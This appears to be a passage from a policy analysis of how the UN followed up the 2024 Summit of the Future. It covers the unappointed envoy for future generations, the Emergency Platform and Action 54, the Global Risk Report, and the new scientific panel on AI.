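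An appointment seemed close at first. On 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint an envoy. Ryder said the appointment would come "in the coming weeks", according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), a progress report by a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar. Campaigners celebrated the news in the World Federalist Movement's *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*. By November the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) was discussing who might get the job.

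Guterres then needed money for the office. His first request for funds after the Summit did not cover the Declaration. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) shows that he asked for about 8.5 million dollars for 2025, all of it for the Pact's main text and the Global Digital Compact. Governments approved 2.9 million, IISD reported. In the United Nations' first budget proposal for 2026, he asked to include the envoy's office in the regular budget, under "strategic foresight".

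In June 2025 a budget committee of member states refused to create the envoy's post. By the following month Guterres's staff had finished terms of reference and a budget for it, to be "ready for consideration when relevant". The UN tracker for paragraph 32(a) lists this milestone as completed but the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and finances, pending further decisions by member states.

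The refusal came as the UN was planning deep cuts. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates*, Guterres told the Assembly's budget committee that his staff had prepared most of the first 2026 budget before UN80 began. The revised version had no post for an envoy, and it proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1 per cent and posts by 18.8 per cent compared with 2025, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative* (2025). A new senior post would have been hard to justify to staff who were about to lose their jobs.

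Money is only part of the explanation. A Secretary-General can name an envoy without the Assembly's permission, and governments did not forbid this when they took note of his proposal. Guterres could have looked for voluntary funding or given the role to someone already on his staff. He waited instead for member states to decide, which gave them a veto that the Declaration had not. He may have judged that an envoy would have little influence over governments that had just refused to fund the post.

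### The case for appointing an envoy anyway

In *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (October 2025), Adam Day of the UN University argued that the cuts made an envoy more useful. He wrote that UN80 lacked a vision beyond saving money. An envoy could ask what kind of organisation would best deal with the largest risks over coming generations, and could help governments decide which of the UN's thousands of tasks to keep. Day gave the example of disaster response, where cuts would save money now but could be very costly later. He also thought an envoy could speak up for small countries and young people, who had little say in the reforms.

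Day is right that a budget cut can cost more than it saves, and somebody should check for this. But an envoy probably could not settle which tasks matter most. Supporters of peacekeeping, vaccination and human rights work can all say that their programmes benefit future generations, so the envoy would have to tell some of them they were wrong, and governments could ignore the advice. Day acknowledged that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget talks.

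Because the UN is short of money, campaigners have also called for an envoy "funded with philanthropic support". They did so in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an open letter published on the Declaration's first anniversary by the School of International Futures (SOIF), a British organisation that promotes foresight. The signatories included the Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, and Thomas Hale, the Oxford political scientist who had supported Guterres's proposals in 2021. They accepted that the UN should not add posts in a crisis without a compelling reason, but thought that this one would more than repay its cost. Some groups lobbied their governments directly, including Generation Squeeze, a Canadian group that wrote to Canada's UN mission, according to SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*.

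Private funding would spare the regular budget and could allow a quick appointment, but the envoy could lose the office if donors lost interest. Longtermist foundations would be among the most likely donors, and their money would revive the complaint by Kaspersen and Wallach that rich people were buying influence over how the world thinks about the future. Governments that had voted down the post might also resent its return with private money. A fund would meet some of these concerns if it had many small donors, gave them no role in choosing the envoy and had a fixed term of several years.

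Jamaica and New Zealand have since chaired a working group on how governments create and review the UN's tasks, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 31 March 2026. Tilbury wrote in August that this had not led to an appointment, and Guterres has not announced one since. The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) described the UN's budget as still under strain in the autumn. The decision will probably fall to the next Secretary-General.

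### The Futures Lab

Guterres never defined the Futures Lab precisely. In the 2021 report he said that several kinds of UN work would "come together" in a lab. The UN would assess the future effects of its major policies and programmes, bring its foresight experts together, report regularly on long-run trends and catastrophic risks, and help governments plan further ahead. The lab could have been a new office with its own staff or just a name for work that different parts of the UN were already doing.

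The UN Futures Lab Network helps people across the UN learn to use foresight, and Tilbury calls it a natural home for much of the work on future generations. In the Declaration, governments promise to encourage "anticipatory planning, foresight and futures literacy" throughout the UN, but they do not name the Futures Lab or give it any tasks.

Training is useful, but it is the easiest part of the plan. Impact assessments are harder because they can embarrass the people running a programme by showing that it will do harm in 30 years' time. Day was still recommending "intergenerational impact assessments" in October 2025 as something an envoy could introduce, which suggests that the UN was not routinely carrying them out. UN80 would have been an obvious occasion to start, since officials were deciding which programmes to shrink and had reason to ask what long-term effects the cuts would have.

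### The Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council is one of the UN Charter's six principal organs. The UN's founders set it up to supervise 11 territories, mostly in Africa and the Pacific, that other countries would govern until they reached self-government or independence. Many of these territories were former colonies of the powers that lost the First World War. The last, Palau, became independent in 1994, and the Council suspended its work that year. World leaders agreed at a 2005 summit to remove the Charter's chapter on the Council, but governments have never done so.

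In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres invited governments to repurpose the Trusteeship Council as a forum that would deliberate "on behalf of succeeding generations" and advise on the global commons, global public goods and global risks. He wanted it to be a "multi-stakeholder body" that included people other than government representatives.

Giving the Trusteeship Council responsibility for future generations is appealing because a trustee looks after another's interests and the Council already has a place in the Charter. The main difficulty is that the Charter limits the Council's job to trust territories and its membership to states. Because no trust territories are left, its only members are the five permanent members of the Security Council. Few people would choose these five to represent future generations, since all of them have nuclear weapons and they include the two countries that emit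 the most greenhouse gases. Governments would almost certainly have to amend the Charter to change the Council's purpose and membership, and any of the five could block the amendment by refusing to ratify it.

Governments could avoid this by creating a new forum through an ordinary Assembly resolution. It would have less standing than a principal organ but could do much the same work. The annual forum proposed in the first draft of the Declaration might have become such a body, but negotiators dropped it.

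None of the Pact's 56 actions is about the Trusteeship Council, and the Declaration does not mention it, although governments agreed separate actions in the Pact on the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. Guterres had wanted one of the envoy's first tasks to be exploring the Trusteeship Council's new role with governments, so the delay in appointing an envoy has also left this idea without an official to promote it.

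### Quieter follow-up

Some work on the Declaration has gone ahead without an envoy. Guterres's office is responsible for setting up a network of "focal points", officials across the UN who are to get their organisations to consider future generations in their everyday work. The office planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have also formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, through which governments press for action. Tilbury argues that such arrangements may matter as much as a prominent envoy, because they make particular people responsible for the subject. That depends on whether the focal points have time and whether their managers listen to them.

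SOIF's *One Year in Practice* gives national examples, such as a futures caucus in Kenya's parliament and the Dutch "Generation Test", which checks whether policies are fair to different generations. These examples show that governments can act on the Declaration's principles at modest cost. They are weaker evidence that the Declaration has influenced governments, since countries such as Finland and Wales set up similar institutions long before it existed.

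The European Commission has made the most substantial response. On 4 March 2026 it adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presented as a contribution to the Pact. The Commission promised to make more use of foresight and impact assessments. It also made its "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals would affect young people, part of its standard lawmaking procedure. It is developing an index to track inequality between generations and plans to report on progress in early 2028, in time for the UN's review. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, is responsible for the strategy.

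Tilbury, who advises the Commission on future generations, contrasts the Commission's speed with the UN's delays. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because the Commission could adopt the strategy without persuading 193 governments. Much of the strategy is also about people already alive. It covers jobs, affordable housing, mental health care, inheritance taxes and regions in decline, and the Youth Check considers the interests of today's young people. Foresight and impact assessments could help people born in the next century, but only if officials look that far ahead.

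## Extreme risks and AI: the risk report, the Emergency Platform and the Global Digital Compact

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres based his proposals about extreme risks on the idea of global public goods. He argued that if countries fail to provide these goods together, they get global public "bads" instead. For example, if one country neglects to monitor disease, an outbreak there can spread to all the others. So even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to help other countries prepare.

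Guterres wanted experts to define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks better, but he thought governments should act before the experts agreed. He compared this to the precautionary principle in environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious harm. He also wanted preparations that would work for any type of crisis, because nobody knows which will come next. It might be another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, or a technology "gone awry" because nobody had regulated it properly.

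General preparations are useful because most disasters call for emergency money, clear lines of communication and staff who have practised. They do less to prevent disasters, which requires different measures for different risks, such as arms control for nuclear war and laboratory safety for accidental outbreaks.

### What governments promised in the Pact

At the start of the Pact for the Future, governments blamed many of the "catastrophic and existential risks" they faced on "the choices we make". They did not define these terms there, and none of the Pact's 56 actions addresses such risks as a category. The most relevant promises are in the chapter on peace and security, which addresses each danger separately.

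Guterres had suggested stronger commitments not to use nuclear weapons and a time frame for eliminating them. Governments recommitted themselves to total elimination but set no date. They also promised to take "all possible steps to prevent nuclear war", so the Pact's main text covers a danger that negotiators had removed from the Declaration on Future Generations.

The promises on biological risks are more practical. Governments said they would improve how they anticipate and prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate releases of dangerous organisms. They also agreed to look for ways to strengthen the ban on biological weapons, including "possible legally binding measures". This could matter a great deal because the treaty banning them has no inspection system.

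Guterres had also wanted internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments agreed to hold urgent talks aimed at "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which could be a treaty or a voluntary code. For other military uses of AI, they promised only to keep assessing the risks.

### The Global Risk Report

Guterres wanted the UN's five-yearly risk report to draw on "the best thinkers and data". The first edition, the United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025), came out in July 2025. It is mainly an opinion survey, so it shows which risks people worry about but gives little independent evidence of how likely they are.

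The United Nations drew more than 100 risks from over 40 reports and cut the list to 28. It ran the survey online between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses, from 136 countries. About 39 per cent of respondents were risk experts or academics and 35 per cent came from civil society. Only 83 answered on behalf of governments. Almost half of all respondents were from Europe or North America. A research institute at the National University of Singapore led the survey's design and analysed the results, according to NUS News.

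Respondents rated each risk from one to seven on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and on how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Each respondent also judged how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five randomly assigned risks.

Failure to act on climate change came top, followed by large-scale pollution and false information. Biological risks came 11th, a new pandemic 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th. The order in the middle of the table means little, because only 1.3 points separated 11th place from 17th, while the top score was 37.2.

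The UN then picked out 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for. The list included AI but not weapons of mass destruction, although the two had almost the same scores for importance and preparedness.

In the survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought AI would do significant damage to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, the highest figure for any risk over that period. But the UN defined this risk broadly, as any adverse effects of progress in AI and related technologies. Its examples were inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, and it did not mention people losing control of AI systems or using them to build weapons. The answers also date from early 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

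The survey is a poor guide to the most extreme risks. Its highest severity rating, "extremely severe impact", could describe either pollution that shortens millions of lives or a war that kills most of humanity. Because the UN then combined severity with likelihood, a familiar harm could easily outrank a rare catastrophe. Guterres had said in 2021 that the UN needed to define extreme risks better.

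The UN also wrote four scenarios for the years to 2050. In the worst, ice shelves collapse, the sea floods major coastal cities and international cooperation breaks down. None of the four includes a nuclear war or a threat to human survival.

Guterres promised a second edition by December 2026, much sooner than his original five-year cycle required. He also promised that by December 2025 the UN would finish its internal procedures for handling complex global shocks. The UN does not appear to have published either.

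### The Emergency Platform

In 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform that a big enough crisis of any kind would trigger automatically. It would have brought together national leaders, UN agencies, international lenders, regional bodies, companies, civil society and scientists, with no permanent staff or headquarters. Governments would have agreed in advance on when it should start and stop, who would take part and how to pay for it. The UN would have held regular exercises to find weaknesses.

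He filled in the details two years later in a policy brief, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The design changed between the report and the brief, and governments adopted little of either version:

| | 2021 report | 2023 policy brief | 2024 Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Rules agreed in advance, with no standing body | A set of protocols, with no standing body | No platform, only a request to "consider approaches" |
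| Start | Automatic, in a big enough crisis | The Secretary-General decides after consulting others | No trigger |
| Participants | Leaders, international bodies, business, civil society and experts | Similar groups, who make commitments and answer for them | Member states, the multilateral system and "relevant stakeholders" |
| End | Criteria to be agreed | A fixed period, which the Secretary-General can extend | No rule |

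The most important change in the brief was to the trigger. Guterres still used the word "automatically", but it now meant that he could convene the platform without new permission from governments each time. He would decide when to do so after considering how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing bodies could cope. He would first consult the President of the General Assembly, the countries and agencies concerned and, "as appropriate", the President of the Security Council. The change made the platform more flexible, but it also gave much more power to one official.

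Guterres had already done something similar without this authority. In April 2022, as food and energy prices rose, he set up a Global Crisis Response Group and recruited six heads of state and government to champion it. The Assembly welcomed the group the following month. This suggests that a Secretary-General can convene willing leaders without the platform. Its main advantage would have been preparation, including a list of experts whom agencies had agreed to lend immediately.

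### Sovereignty, the Security Council and overlap

Governments responded positively to the idea in early consultations, according to Guterres, but they wanted to know what would trigger the platform, who would fund it and how it would avoid duplicating other bodies' work.

One worry was about sovereignty, since a UN official who could declare a global emergency might press a country to accept outside help or change its policies. Guterres answered that the platform would respect states' independence and that each state would remain primarily responsible for helping people on its territory. He did not ask for power to send people across borders or give orders to governments, but he did want participants to make commitments and be held to them, which would put some pressure on them.

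The Security Council was a harder problem, because it has the main responsibility for international peace. If a war caused a global crisis, the Secretary-General might use the platform to organise a response that a permanent member would have vetoed. Guterres replied that the platform would support the UN's main organs and help carry out their decisions. His reply does not settle what would happen if the Council were deadlocked.

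The complaint about overlap was stronger still. The World Health Organization (WHO) already leads on disease, and other UN bodies coordinate humanitarian aid. Guterres said the platform would provide political support and leave daily operations to these agencies. But he also wanted them to report to him on their part in the joint response while remaining accountable to their own governing bodies. An agency's head could then face conflicting demands during an emergency.

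The Quaker UN Office (2023) backed the Emergency Platform but told governments that the brief had not considered how responding to shocks could also help build peace. The Stimson Center (2024) valued the platform because it would let the Secretary-General release existing resources and involve groups beyond governments and UN agencies.

### What remains in Action 54

Action 54 of the United Nations Pact covers complex global shocks but does not mention an Emergency Platform. Governments kept much of Guterres's definition of such a shock as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and people and affects several sectors at once. They also promised to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening member states and coordinating the multilateral system during crises, but gave him no standing authority to activate a platform.

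The rest of Action 54 consists mostly of safeguards. Governments asked the Secretary-General to consider better approaches "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them, without duplicating the work of other UN bodies. Responses must follow the principle of "national ownership and consent". Governments also specified that an armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock, although its wider effects could be. This clearly narrowed the idea of a system for every kind of disaster, since Guterres had included "a new war" in his 2021 list of possible crises.

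Follow-up has been slow. *Action 54(a)*, a page on the UN's tracker for the Pact, shows that Guterres's office had completed two milestones by January 2026. It had created an internal task team and prepared a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms and set out definitions. The office planned to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025.

### An engineered pandemic under each design

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus that spreads easily and kills a tenth of the people it infects. It reaches 30 countries before doctors identify it.

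Under the 2021 design, the outbreak would trigger the platform once it met the agreed criteria. WHO would still lead the medical response. The platform would bring national leaders together with vaccine makers, lenders and shipping companies to deal with export bans, closed borders and governments running out of money. Many of the officials would have practised for this. The criteria would be hard to choose. If they depended on the number of deaths, the platform might start too late to stop a fast-spreading virus, but a lower threshold would cause false alarms. The 2023 version would let the Secretary-General act on early evidence.

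Under the 2024 text, WHO would do the same work and the Secretary-General could invite the same people. But he would have to organise the meeting during the emergency, with no agreed trigger and perhaps no staff ready. If one country accused another of releasing the virus, the Security Council might take up the accusation and a permanent member might block action. The Secretary-General could still work on the pandemic's wider effects, but governments could dispute how far his role extended.

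The 2021 design would probably save time, which matters when cases double every few days. But none of the three texts would prevent a government from keeping its vaccine doses for itself. In the 2023 brief, Guterres acknowledged that international bodies had failed to secure a fair distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, even though they had quickly set up schemes to share them. The platform would also start only after a virus was spreading. For a virus that could threaten human survival, preventing its release would be more important, and the Pact's promises on biological weapons are more relevant to that than Action 54 is.

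### From one sentence on AI to a scientific panel

AI was a minor part of the Global Digital Compact that Guterres proposed in 2021. Most of the principles he suggested were about internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content. He gave AI one sentence, saying the Compact could promote regulation to keep the technology "aligned with shared global values". He did not say what those values were or who would regulate it.

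By the time governments negotiated the Compact, ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue. In October 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its final report, published days before the Summit of the Future, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. Governments included both in the Compact. They were more cautious about the body's proposal for a global fund, and asked Guterres to take it into account when developing options for voluntary financing.

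The last of the adopted Compact's five objectives is to improve the international governance of AI. Under this objective, governments call for a "risk-based approach" and "robust human oversight", and promise to help developing countries build and use AI. They do not mention catastrophic or existential risks there, and they do not promise to regulate AI companies. The Compact applies only to the "non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons and other uses of AI in war.

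Governments asked the scientific panel to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would let governments and others discuss policy alongside existing UN meetings. Neither can make binding rules, which made them easier to agree on than a regulator. Shared evidence could still help governments that lack their own AI experts.

### The panel, the Dialogue and the United States

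The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions. The members named in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) include researchers from Brazil, China, Senegal, Singapore and the United States. Their mandate is "strictly scientific" and non-political, and they are to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree.

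The US government opposed the project even though an American sits on the panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

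This is a weak objection to the panel itself, because the panel can only publish evidence. The US government may have been more concerned about what would follow, and Guterres gave it some reason to be when he launched the panel's first report on 1 July 2026. UN News (2026) reported that he told governments "do not wait" and argued that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome.

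The panel mainly warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). It also found that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, and warned that the chance to write common rules might not last (The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026)). The two countries are almost certainly the United States and China. If either rejected the rules, much of the most advanced AI would fall outside them, however many other governments signed up.

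The warning about safeguards applies to extreme risks because a more capable system can do more damage if its safeguards fail. But it applies equally to everyday harms such as fraud, so it does not show that the panel considers AI a threat to human survival. Governments left the panel free to study that question but did not require it to.

The panel released its findings shortly before the first Global Dialogue, which governments had scheduled for July in Geneva. The panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Governments will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.
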